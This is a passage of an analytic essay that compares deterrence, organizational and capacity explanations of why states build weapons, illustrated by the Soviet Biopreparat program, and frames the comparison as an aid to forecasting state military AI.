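# Bureaucratic Momentum in Secret Weapons Programs and the Forecasting of State Military AI

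## Two explanations of why states build weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. Around the same time it founded Biopreparat, a civilian front for the largest biological weapons program in history. Why would a state renounce a weapon while expanding its effort to make it?

Political scientists usually explain why states build weapons in one of two ways. Deterrence logic is the explanation that states seek weapons to deter, match or defeat foreign threats, and adjust their effort as those threats change. The other explanation is that programs advance or stall because of organizational drivers, meaning the interests, routines and information control of the services, ministries, laboratories, advisers and contractors involved. The choice between these explanations affects forecasts as well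 as accounts of the past. An analyst forecasting military AI (AI developed for or used by armed forces, from logistics to autonomous weapons) will watch what rivals are building if they think threats drive it, but will pay more attention to budgets and careers if they think organizations do.

### Deterrence logic, premise by premise

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, lays out the deterrence argument, which he calls the security model, before criticizing it. According to this model, no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state must respond to a rival's arsenal. Strong states build their own bomb, while weak states rely on an ally that has one, though they can't be sure the ally would risk retaliation to defend them.

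If this is right, every new arsenal threatens another state, and the bomb spreads from rival to rival: to the Soviet Union after Hiroshima, to China after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, to India after China's test, and to Pakistan after India's. By the same reasoning, states hold back when they face little threat. Argentina and Brazil, which had last fought each other in 1828, jointly renounced their nuclear programs in 1990 because, on this account, neither had much to fear from the other.

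*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) uses as an epigraph a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The remark is a concise statement of deterrence logic, but Brazil is an awkward example of it, because Sagan cites Brazil in the 1980s as a country whose military could set up secret nuclear programs to serve its parochial interests.

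Analysts usually assume, without saying so, that "the state" is a single decision-maker. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) spelled out this assumption and labeled it Model I, the rational policy model. In Model I, a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring, and it picks the best option. The analyst then infers from a nation's action that it must have had a goal the action served. Allison's example was from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was paying for an expensive missile defense system while pursuing better relations with Washington, and American observers wondered what single objective could explain both. This is a puzzle only if one actor chose both policies. The puzzle of the treaty and Biopreparat depends on the same assumption.

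Sagan's main complaint is that too many histories begin with a decision to build the bomb and then search backward for the threat that "must" have caused it, relying partly on statements by leaders who have every reason to say they acted in the national interest. According to Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, only about a fifth of the states able to build nuclear weapons had done so as of 2006, despite decades of predictions that most would. Defenders of the security model credit alliances and export controls for the shortfall, but Hymans replies that the relevant technology had spread long before the controls became effective. His figures seriously weaken the claim that every state that can build the bomb will. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that a badly threatened state without a reliable protector will try, although Hymans thinks the narrow claim tends to turn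 into the broad one, since any protector may later become an enemy.

### Governments as many players

Allison proposed two alternatives to treating the state as a single mind. In Model II, the organizational process model, apparent national choices are the output of large organizations following standard procedures. The analyst identifies which organization produced each part of an event and expects to find that it already had a routine for producing that kind of thing. In Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, events result from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

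He explained the difference with a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves on a screen. At first the observer assumes that one player is following a plan to win. After several games, the observer might instead suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players bargaining over every move. Bargaining could explain why Black loses a knight for no gain to the team while the black rook becomes chief guardian of the palace on that side of the board.

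Sagan applied this way of thinking to weapons in what he calls the domestic politics model. The main actors are the nuclear energy establishment, units within the armed forces, and politicians whose party or public favors the bomb. When a coalition of them grows strong enough to control the decision, through political power or control of information, the program thrives. In this model, officials can interpret foreign threats in more than one way, and a threat mainly gives people who already wanted the weapon a chance to push for it. Sagan describes weapons programs as "solutions looking for a problem." His main example is India's 1974 nuclear test.

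Realists, the scholars who defend the security model, grant that military services squabble. They say this determines whether a country builds 500 missiles or 1,000, but that nearly everyone in a government will agree on the need to respond once an enemy has the bomb. That seems a fair reply when a rival's weapon is visible and terrifying. It is less convincing when officials cannot see what the rival has or cannot say what their own weapon would be for. Sagan admits that his own side has a large gap, since nobody had a well-developed theory of when such coalitions form and win.

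Sagan also offers a norms model, in which states acquire weapons for the same reason they acquire flags or national airlines: they believe a modern state must have them. His example is France, whose prime minister started secret weapons research in December 1954 and whose defense ministry released money the following May, both before the Suez crisis of 1956, which realists often treat as the decisive shock. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a Soviet threat at least as serious and built no nuclear weapons. Sagan concludes that French leaders wanted the bomb chiefly to prove that France was still a great power. By the 1990s the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had changed what the weapon symbolized, and Ukraine, also under economic pressure, gave up the more than 4,000 warheads it had inherited. The norms model helps explain why the Soviet Union signed a weapons ban, since a state may sign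 one to look respectable. It does little to explain why the Soviet Union built the banned weapons in secret, because a weapon that other states don't know about can't impress them.

### How a program gathers momentum

Bureaucratic momentum is the tendency of a weapons program to continue or grow because organizations and careers depend on it, regardless of whether its security rationale still holds. Several mechanisms can produce it.

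In Sagan's account, ideas for new weapons tend to come from scientists in state laboratories, who find the work exciting and know that it brings in money and prestige. They need a military patron whose service would gain a mission from the weapon, and may create one if they cannot find one. Neither the scientists nor the patron can approve the weapon, so they take their own assessment of its costs and benefits to the political leadership. An alliance of this kind advanced Soviet germ weapons.

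Once a program is approved, it gets a budget, and each year's budget starts from the previous year's. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) opposes bureaucratic explanations of policy but summarizes their logic well. If policy comes out of standard procedures, behavior at time t will differ only incrementally from behavior at time t−1. Nobody has to plan this continuity. *The American Warfare State*, a book on the domestic politics of military spending, treats the country's permanent arms industry as a by-product of institutions each pursuing their own goals. *The Many Lines of Defense* likewise traces American weapons buying to a shifting balance among companies, military services and legislators, and argues that neither strategic need nor a unified military-industrial complex is enough to explain it.

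Spending of this sort can end up adding little usable force. According to *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025), American budgets put innovation ahead of deterrence, and hypersonic weapons, which are very expensive and very slow to develop, will probably add nothing to deterrence in the near term. A planner could still defend them as a long-term investment, so this pattern is consistent with bureaucratic momentum but doesn't prove it.

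Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the major American weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years. He developed the economic explanation furthest. In it, contractors' need for new orders puts two pressures on government. Under the "follow-on" imperative, a producer whose current contract is running out receives a new one that keeps the production line running. Under the "bail-out" imperative, a producer in financial trouble receives a contract. Many of the decisions fit this explanation.

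MIRV, the program to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, did not fit well, and Kurth thought strategic and bureaucratic motives explained it better. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) acknowledges that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger could hardly oppose the Pentagon over MIRV, but notes that they did defy the hawks over China and nationwide missile defense, so fear of the hawks cannot have been the overriding reason.

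Kurth's mechanism may not apply outside the United States, either. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (1984), a review article that applied his framework to the Soviet Union, concluded that the causes of Soviet weapons decisions were generally the opposite of the American ones, as one would expect where the state is strong and society weak. A Soviet ministry had production plans and jobs to protect but no shareholders.

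Organizations can also control what leaders know about the enemy. Threat inflation means overstating an adversary's capability or intent, knowingly or not, in a way that supports a program. Andrew Cockburn wrote *The Threat*, one of the books reviewed in that article, to counter American officials who exaggerated Soviet strength to justify the weapons they favored. Organizations can limit the options leaders see, too. Allison noticed that a department may offer its superiors one real option between two absurd extremes. Secrecy makes both practices more effective. Compartmentalization, which limits each person to the secrets needed for their job, protects a program from spies, but the few people able to challenge an estimate may then be the ones who wrote it.

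Careers are the least visible mechanism because the people involved seldom think they are acting out of self-interest. Hymans cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied American nuclear weapons laboratories and described how easily scientists conflate job security, technical safety and international security. *Silo Busters*, an account of the American MX missile, compares missile planning to spending a lifetime on one algebra problem that no teacher ever grades, until the routine of working on it matters more than the solution.

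### When is a program irrational?

A program with strong momentum may still be a good idea, so judging its merits requires a separate standard. A program is strategically rational if its expected security benefit, given the information leaders could reasonably have obtained, justifies its costs and risks. Under this standard, leaders are responsible for what they could have learned by asking, but not for what nobody could have told them. Writers on weapons programs often confuse three situations that this standard distinguishes.

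A government can make a sound decision on false information. Krasner recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, and its commander would not guarantee that a limited air strike would destroy them all. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Kennedy had other reasons to avoid a strike, but even if this had been the only one, he would have reasoned well from a false premise.

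A choice can also serve one organization without making the state safer, even though everyone involved may be acting sensibly given their position.

Finally, a program may continue after its original reason has gone. A program that passed the test in its first year might fail it in its tenth, so the result for the founding decision does not carry over to later ones. Persistence alone also does not show that bureaucratic interests kept a program going. France, for example, was still reluctant to stop nuclear testing in the mid-1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Officials cited modernization and warhead safety, and Sagan adds that French leaders valued the tests as symbols of their country's rank.

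In the hard cases, both explanations apply. A laboratory may supply the estimate of the threat and also stand to run the program that answers it. The leader who approves the money may then be acting reasonably on false information that arose from the laboratory's organizational interest. A historian who reads only the leader's papers will find deterrence logic in them.

### Krasner's objection

Krasner thought the bureaucratic account excused leaders, because voters have nobody to punish if the bureaucracy makes policy. But his main argument was that officials do not bargain as independent powers. A president appoints the heads of the departments, decides whose advice to hear, and can move tasks and money between agencies.

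They do not reliably argue for their own departments either, contrary to the field's favorite saying, "where you stand depends upon where you sit." During the missile crisis, the secretary of defense took a much milder line than the military. Over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the prerogatives of the generals. Krasner also examined Allison's evidence in detail. Allison blamed a fight between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force for a ten-day delay in the spy flight that found the missiles. Krasner attributed five of those days to the fight and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He added that incremental routines cannot explain sudden reversals such as Nixon's opening to China.

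He made two concessions that matter a good deal for weapons programs. The first is that bureaucratic interests can decide policy when the president is not paying attention. The second is that Allison is more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they reach them. For example, Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500, but by Allison's account the ships may never have moved.

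A crisis that takes up all of a president's time is close to the worst place to look for bureaucratic power. It should be easier to find in a secret program that runs for twenty years under several leaders, in compartments few of them ever enter. But Hymans notes that nuclear programs are often both secret and tightly controlled by the top leader. Krasner's argument therefore depends on how much attention leaders paid to a program, which can be checked in each case.

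### Are the models clear enough to test?

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) criticizes the logic of those models. It sorts models of policymaking by whether there is one decision maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether they are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison presented Models II and III as different theories, but both could fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational players, conflicting goals and incomplete information. If it is unclear how two models differ, evidence for one is hard to tell from evidence for the other. The paper also finds that many of Allison's hypotheses follow only loosely from his assumptions, and that several propositions in Model II are logically wrong.

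They also criticized Model I as much too simple. It assumes that a state knows everything it needs to know, whereas real governments are deeply uncertain about what their rivals have and intend. Adding this uncertainty to the model strengthens the deterrence explanation. A rational state that does not know what its rival is developing may build a weapon it turns out not to need, so deterrence can explain the waste without assuming bureaucratic scheming.

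Allison and his collaborators responded to critics with mixed success. To account for officials who ignored their departments' interests, Allison allowed for national, group and personal motives too, which preserves the theory but weakens its predictions. In 1972 he and Morton Halperin merged Models II and III, which Bendor and Hammond thought was a step in the wrong direction. In 1999 he and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of his book on the crisis, but Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it left some of the old conceptual problems unresolved.

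Bendor and Hammond themselves supply what may be the best defense of the approach, though it is a modest one. Before Allison, scholars rarely compared rival explanations of the same event. Making such comparisons is still useful despite the faults in his particular models.

### Capacity, a third explanation

Both explanations so far concern why anyone would want a weapon. The capacity explanation is that states pursue a weapon when they have the money, skills and industry to build it. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* used data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology and found that states are more likely to produce nuclear weapons when they are better able to, whether through foreign help or their own industry.

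Technical ability does not determine whether a state builds a weapon, since about four-fifths of the capable states in Hymans's count did not build one. Ability can even make a weapon less likely. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civilian nuclear program increases a state's technical capacity, but argues that it also has political effects that lower the odds of a bomb, such as a greater chance that outsiders will detect a parallel weapons effort. Sagan, writing later about states that could build the bomb but have not, objected to studying the supply of technology and the demand for weapons separately, because each affects the other.

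That entanglement makes capacity hard to separate from organizational drivers. A large, well-funded institute is part of a state's ability to build a weapon, and it also lobbies for one. If a program starts soon after such an institute opens, the timing alone is not enough to tell whether the government acted because it could or because the institute's director asked.

### Five questions for every case

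Almost any weapon can be explained in more than one way after the fact. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* makes this point about the SS-20, a Soviet regional missile whose deployment fits several explanations equally well. Asking the same questions about every program, including the awkward cases, makes it harder to choose an explanation before examining the evidence.

1. Who proposed the program? A request from political leaders or war planners who name a particular rival fits deterrence logic. A proposal from the laboratory or ministry that would run the work fits the organizational explanation, although scientists are sometimes the first to see a real danger.

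2. Did a plan for use come before the money? If planners could say whom the weapon would deter or defeat, and how, the security case at least existed. A doctrine written years later for a weapon already in hand suggests a solution that found its problem.

3. Did effort follow changes in the threat? Budgets and staff should rise and fall with the danger, as leaders understood it at the time, if deterrence logic is right. Under momentum they keep growing when the danger shrinks. Under the capacity explanation they track money and skills.

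4. Did leaders have independent review? This means advice from people with access to the secrets and no stake in the program. Without it, a leader's sincere belief in a threat says little about whether the threat was real.

5. What ended the program, or sustained it? The security model points to a change abroad. Sagan's domestic politics model points to a new government, or to the defeat of the program's patrons at home. A program that stops only when the money runs out leaves the capacity explanation in play.

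## How Soviet scientists and generals won approval for Biopreparat, 1969 to 1974

By the late 1960s the Soviet germ weapons program was about forty years old, and its commanders were thinking of closing it. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, remembered it as desultory and unproductive. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons. Most of the Defense Ministry's top officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to germ weapons, and Soviet biologists had fallen far behind their Western colleagues.

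Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theory of heredity won the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, bears much of the blame for the lag. While he had their support, Soviet biologists could not openly teach or practice genetics. Lysenko lost his protection when Khrushchev fell in 1964, but his followers kept senior posts, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Some geneticists had continued their work in secret at physics and chemistry institutes, where sympathetic directors hired them under false pretenses. One leading center, the Institute of Molecular Genetics, grew out of an atomic energy institute.

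A 1967 decree doesn't fit this picture of neglect. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued the top secret decree on August 17, calling for preparations to match what they saw as a successful American chemical and biological program. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, couldn't obtain the decree but found a reference to it in the index of the Central Committee's closed files. Zilinskas quotes him as evidence that the program was stagnating, which is odd because the order suggests that Soviet leaders were worried. Perhaps the order had little effect. Even so, Soviet leaders had put their fear of American germ weapons on record about three years before the biologists began their campaign.

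### Ovchinnikov's proposal

Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to revive the program, wanted money for molecular biology and doesn't seem to have cared much about weapons. In the Soviet Union, only the party and the state could provide that money, and they also controlled scientists' careers. A party committee had to approve every institute director and laboratory head, and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved the leaders of the Academy of Sciences.

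Ovchinnikov did well under this system. He joined the party in 1962, at 28, and was running a laboratory by 1967. The Academy made him a full member in 1970, which Zilinskas thinks required the Politburo's consent. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated weapons development and production across ministries.

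Ovchinnikov had contacts in the West and could see that American genetics was pulling ahead. His colleague Aleksandr Baev later recalled being struck by the news that Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics research. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov thought the only quick way to get comparable support was to tell Soviet leaders that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make weapons.

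Ovchinnikov reportedly made this case in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. The account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who became the program's first defector in 1989. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy. He said Ovchinnikov modeled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist had urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons in secret cities. By his account, Ovchinnikov called the new biology vital to national defense and asked for a long commitment with large state funding. Pasechnik was certain that Ovchinnikov had first won the support of senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh. Slides on the program from CISSM (2013), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, attribute a 1971 memorandum to four scientists, including Ovchinnikov and Baev.

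Ovchinnikov supposedly summed up the tactic by saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas, whose source is a 2005 interview with a former weapons scientist, allows that the remark may be apocryphal. *The Wall Street Journal* had printed another version in 1984, in which the Committee ignores vaccines but hails a virus as a great victory. Ovchinnikov may have said something like this more than once, or people may have attributed a laboratory joke to him because his was the most famous name available.

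Several writers agree about the motive. The CISSM slides call it "parochial," driven by competition for research money. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports on a talk by the historian Milton Leitenberg and writes that biologists saw the program as a quick way to restart Soviet genetics. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, similarly describes scientists using military interest to get funding. All three accounts depend on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the program, and therefore on the same interviews, so they are not independent.

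The one piece of outside evidence is a note by the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who met Ovchinnikov in 1985 and recorded his claim that Brezhnev had personally backed modernizing Soviet biology. Ovchinnikov spoke of medicine and agriculture, as he would have to with an American, so the note supports the claim that he had access to Brezhnev but not the story about weapons.

Vadim Ivanov, who later directed Ovchinnikov's old institute, gave a different account in 2013. He said Ovchinnikov had convinced the leadership that the country needed "biosecurity" against natural and man-made threats. Ivanov was praising a predecessor, and by then Russia officially denied that an offensive program had ever existed. Still, he agreed with the weapons scientists that it was Ovchinnikov who persuaded the leadership.

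### Smirnov and the General Staff

Ovchinnikov's military patron was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War and then served as Stalin's minister of health. Smirnov, whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare," took over the General Staff directorate responsible for germ weapons soon after Stalin's death.

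By the late 1960s Smirnov was defending about fifteen years of his own work. Critics in the Defense Ministry complained that the program wasn't "solving problems" and that growing Soviet nuclear strength had made it unnecessary. President Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in November 1969 probably helped the critics, since American officials had concluded that such weapons were not militarily useful. Ovchinnikov's science let Smirnov answer that outdated methods had caused the program's poor record.

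Zilinskas also thinks that Smirnov was genuinely worried about American research, but part of the evidence is weak. He says Smirnov had undoubtedly seen two articles on genetic weapons. One, by two retired Soviet generals, came out in 1977, years too late to influence the decision, although it cites American budget documents from 1963 and 1970. The other appeared in an American army journal in November 1970, and Smirnov could have read it in time. A Soviet officer might easily have given it too much weight, because such an article in a Soviet military journal nearly always meant that officials approved of the idea, and Soviet readers may have assumed the same of American journals.

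The decision gave Smirnov a bigger job. The General Staff abolished his old directorate and created the 15th Directorate to run the new program, and he led it until 1985. The rest of the Defense Ministry gained less from the decision and seems to have been less interested in it. It was "not enthused," according to the CISSM slides, and partly carried on with the older methods.

### What the Politburo was told

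In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet military planners about how the leadership had made decisions. General Andrian Danilevich told them that Brezhnev took very little interest in military affairs and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the defense minister determine what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy institute, said that the General Staff also defined the threats those forces were supposed to meet. He thought this created serious conflicts of interest, and he did not recall the Politburo seriously challenging it.

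These are close to the conditions under which Krasner, a critic of bureaucratic explanations, conceded that bureaucratic interests can decide policy. But applying them to germ weapons requires an inference, because about 90 percent of the interview material, by Zilinskas's estimate, concerns nuclear weapons, and the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes. Zilinskas infers from the general pattern that the Politburo left the military side of genetic engineering to the General Staff.

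But Brezhnev did take some interest in the biology. One of Ovchinnikov's former students said that Ovchinnikov had impressed Brezhnev with his "imagination and knowledge." Once Brezhnev favored something, officials would tell each other that "there is an opinion" and carry it out without questions. Brezhnev may have trusted the generals about the need for a weapon while they trusted the Academy about the science, in which case nobody had to judge the proposal as a whole.

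He may also have had a political reason to say yes. He was improving relations with Washington, and some of his colleagues objected. At a 1971 Politburo meeting he reportedly said, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." He promised that massive military programs would continue and would let the country act more aggressively by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas suggests that a new germ weapons program, built on Western science, would have helped him show that he intended to keep this promise.

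The Politburo received unreliable information. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces. The General Staff passed them upward and secured money for projects that its generals and their industrial allies favored. Zilinskas gives many examples of this exaggeration, but he only infers that the GRU also exaggerated the threat from germ weapons. The evidence from inside the laboratories is more direct. All the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where officers of the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was developing germ weapons and the Soviet Union had to follow. Some found the briefings crude.

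The heads of the KGB and GRU would have seen raw reports showing that the Americans had closed their program, but they may not have passed them on. Anyone who raised the closures could be told that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and companies. This was believable because the US Army had earlier placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. Few people were in a position to object, because the Soviet Union classified germ weapons even more tightly than nuclear ones. Zilinskas doubts that more than a few members of the General Staff knew the older Soviet program existed.

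### When did the leadership decide?

The decision papers are still classified, and the officers who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book, reports that Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the program. Historians have had to reconstruct the decision from later testimony, and their dates differ.

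Sources differ on when Soviet leaders approved the program and created Biopreparat. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, places the Central Committee's approval "precisely at the end of 1971." Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, though he also calls it the 1972 decision. He says a top secret 1971 edict gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers started the new program in 1971, in 1972 the Council of Ministers set up a secret interagency council to supervise it, and another joint decree established Biopreparat in 1973. FAS gives the same dates for the council and Biopreparat. Ivanov's list of the relevant decrees starts only in 1973.

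The records of the 15th Directorate are also confusing. Zilinskas cites a Defense Ministry order of January 11, 1973, and a Central Committee decision of June 25, 1973, which would mean that the ministry acted five months before the party told it to. The order that formally created Biopreparat as an industrial association followed in April 1974.

Most of these dates fit together if the leadership approved the program in 1971 and its officials spent the next three years building the organization. That sequence is an inference, and the timing matters for judging the leaders' motives. If they approved the program in 1971, they had already decided to cheat when their government signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. If they didn't fully commit until 1973, they may have decided to cheat only after signing.

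### Zilinskas's six factors

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. He does not sort them by type, and most of them belong partly to a second category.

| Factor | Main type | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| The older program gave advocates an institutional base | Organizational | It also supplied experienced staff, which is a form of capacity |
| A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover | Capacity | Civilian institutes gained a stake in the program |
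| Leading biologists persuaded the Politburo | Organizational | They argued from an American threat |
| The military was inclined to acquire any new Western technology and had ample money | Organizational | Copying a rival is also a response to a threat, and money is capacity |
| The General Staff thought germ weapons could improve the balance against the United States and China | Threat | The General Staff also defined the threat |
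| The state could probably keep the program secret | Capacity | Secrecy also made a surprise attack possible |

Sorted this way, three of the six are organizational, two concern capacity and one concerns threat. Timing is a better guide than this count to how much each one mattered. Rivalry with the United States, the civilian industry, the habit of copying Western weapons and the ability to keep secrets were in place while the old program lacked direction. Then, around 1970, genetics advanced, relations with China became dangerous, and Ovchinnikov reached the top of Soviet science. Zilinskas writes that the new program became a reality only when Ovchinnikov used his influence and convinced Smirnov.

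Capacity explains less about Biopreparat's approval than the table might suggest. The Soviet Union had money, factories and trained microbiologists but was badly short of molecular biologists. Carus observes that Soviet scientists at the end of the 1960s lacked the skill the work required. The leadership was paying to create an ability it did not have, which is roughly what Ovchinnikov wanted.

### The threats as Moscow saw them

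The case for deterrence as a motive is stronger than the story of the ambitious biochemist implies. Soviet planners called their running assessment of the country's standing against its rivals the "correlation of forces," and in the early 1970s the General Staff believed that it heavily favored the United States. Danilevich recalled that the Soviets lagged in missile quality, in putting several warheads on one missile, and in nuclear command and control. Officers who had seen the country fall behind in these areas had reason to take a warning about American genetics seriously, even from someone who stood to gain by it.

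China worried them as well. In the summer of 1966 an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the 4,300-kilometer border to support their country's territorial claims, and in 1969 the two armies fought there. According to Danilevich, the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. In April 1970 two senior Soviet officials, one of them the premier's son-in-law, told Americans that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons were poorly suited to stopping a mass incursion at many points along a border. The General Staff did not feel comfortable about China until the late 1970s.

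Germ weapons might have been useful in some of the wars that Soviet planners imagined. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the General Staff distinguished five kinds of war, from an immediate all-out nuclear exchange to a local conventional conflict. After a nuclear exchange, disease could strike the survivors and slow America's recovery, which mattered to planners who expected their own country to be left worse off. In a war with limited nuclear use, germ weapons could disable ports and airfields behind the front with less risk of escalation. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, whose population the Soviet Union could not match. Zilinskas calls their answers educated conjectures. The scientists had heard these ideas from military colleagues, and none had clearance to see a war plan.

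Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's renunciation. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American germ weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. According to Wellerstein, Soviet officials assumed the Americans would cheat because they would have done so in the Americans' place.

American agencies gave the program's advocates some encouragement. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the Americans. After November 1969 they added a claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive germ weapons program. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year.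 Garthoff noted that Soviet leaders intensified their germ weapons work after receiving the false reports, and dated the change to January 1973. If they had approved the program at the end of 1971, they did so only a few months after the operation ended.

Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed gave him reason to think it had, and Central Committee papers obtained in 2006 never mention it. This evidence is limited, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and few of the people who knew about the original decision have talked. The 2012 book was less definite. FAS reports that it called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. That seems the safer conclusion, because a false report from a trusted agent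 would have been useful to Smirnov even if he was already sure the Americans were cheating.

If the deception did sway the Politburo, its decision looks less irrational, because its members were relying on false information from their rival. But Soviet leaders who wanted to test the claim could have asked why their intelligence services never located an American program between 1971 and 1992.

### Why a secret weapon could not deter

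To deter an enemy, a state has to let the enemy know roughly what it can do. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defense chief, made a deterrent threat in 1938 when he announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against any aggressor who used them first. His superiors thought him indiscreet. In the 1970s the Soviet Union went further with chemical weapons and led American officials to overestimate its capabilities.

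The Soviet Union kept its entire germ weapons program secret, and after signing the Biological Weapons Convention it could not acknowledge that the program existed. Zilinskas lists the lost deterrent value among the disadvantages of secrecy. The Soviet Union also could not use a hidden program to persuade the Americans to abandon theirs, and the Americans had already done so publicly.

This rules out deterrence in the strict sense, but not the wider argument that states also arm to defeat their enemies. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, reportedly valued germ weapons as a surprise advantage that cost a small fraction of what other arms did. By this reasoning, the treaty helped the Soviet Union, because countries that obeyed it would be less prepared. Cheating was also easy, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site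 inspections.

The argument holds together only if the Soviet military had some idea of whom it meant to surprise, and how.

### Answering the five questions

Nobody has found a request for the new program from war planners. In every detailed account, scientists proposed it and the general in charge of the existing program adopted it. However, Carus notes that the 2012 history relied mostly on interviews with bench scientists and their managers. They would naturally remember a decision made by scientists, and might never have heard about an earlier request from the General Staff.

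No one has found a plan for using the weapons that predates the funding, either. The two delivery systems that historians can document could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so the Soviets had no known way to strike Americans there after a nuclear war, as the idea required. Leitenberg infers that the targets must have been Europe and China, yet according to Wellerstein's notes on his 2012 talk, the Soviets were apparently not thinking of China. The CISSM slides raise the possibility that this was a weapons program "run amok." Wellerstein was tempted by that idea but didn't think it passed "logical muster," and Carus finds it hard to believe that such a huge program produced such limited weapons. A closed archive may hold a plan. On present evidence, Smirnov won approval by showing that a weapon was possible and that the Americans might get it first.

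The growth of the Soviet program fits the threat from China better than the threat from the United States. The Soviet Union expanded its program just after the United States gave up its own and while relations between the two were improving, which is the opposite of what we would expect from deterrence logic. The danger from China had grown, but a leadership reacting mainly to China would have had little reason to wait for molecular biology when the older program already had weapons that worked.

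As far as historians know, Soviet leaders had no independent review of the proposal. Ovchinnikov was one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, so the Politburo would have had to ask either him or the other adviser to assess his own proposal. The interagency council created in 1972 was not independent either, because its members came from the Defense Ministry, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries, all of which took part in the program.

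The old weapons program survived because its managers found new allies before its critics could close it. The alliance soon grew as five Academy institutes received work under the secret decrees. In 1974 the leadership also issued a public edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. Ovchinnikov now had the money he had wanted from the start for Soviet biology, though much of it depended on weapons work.

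## Why Biopreparat kept growing after the treaty, 1975 to 1992

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on March 26, 1975. The Soviet Union had ratified the treaty, so its germ weapons program was now illegal, but the program kept growing. That same year, according to Smithson, the secret council that supervised the program's research approved a proposal by Igor Domaradskij for five new lines of genetic work. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, dates the expansion from 1972 to 1987.

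Brezhnev, who had authorized the new program, was still in power when the treaty took effect in 1975, and he let the program continue. Of the leaders who could have stopped it, he was the most clearly in favor.

### Who paid and who benefited

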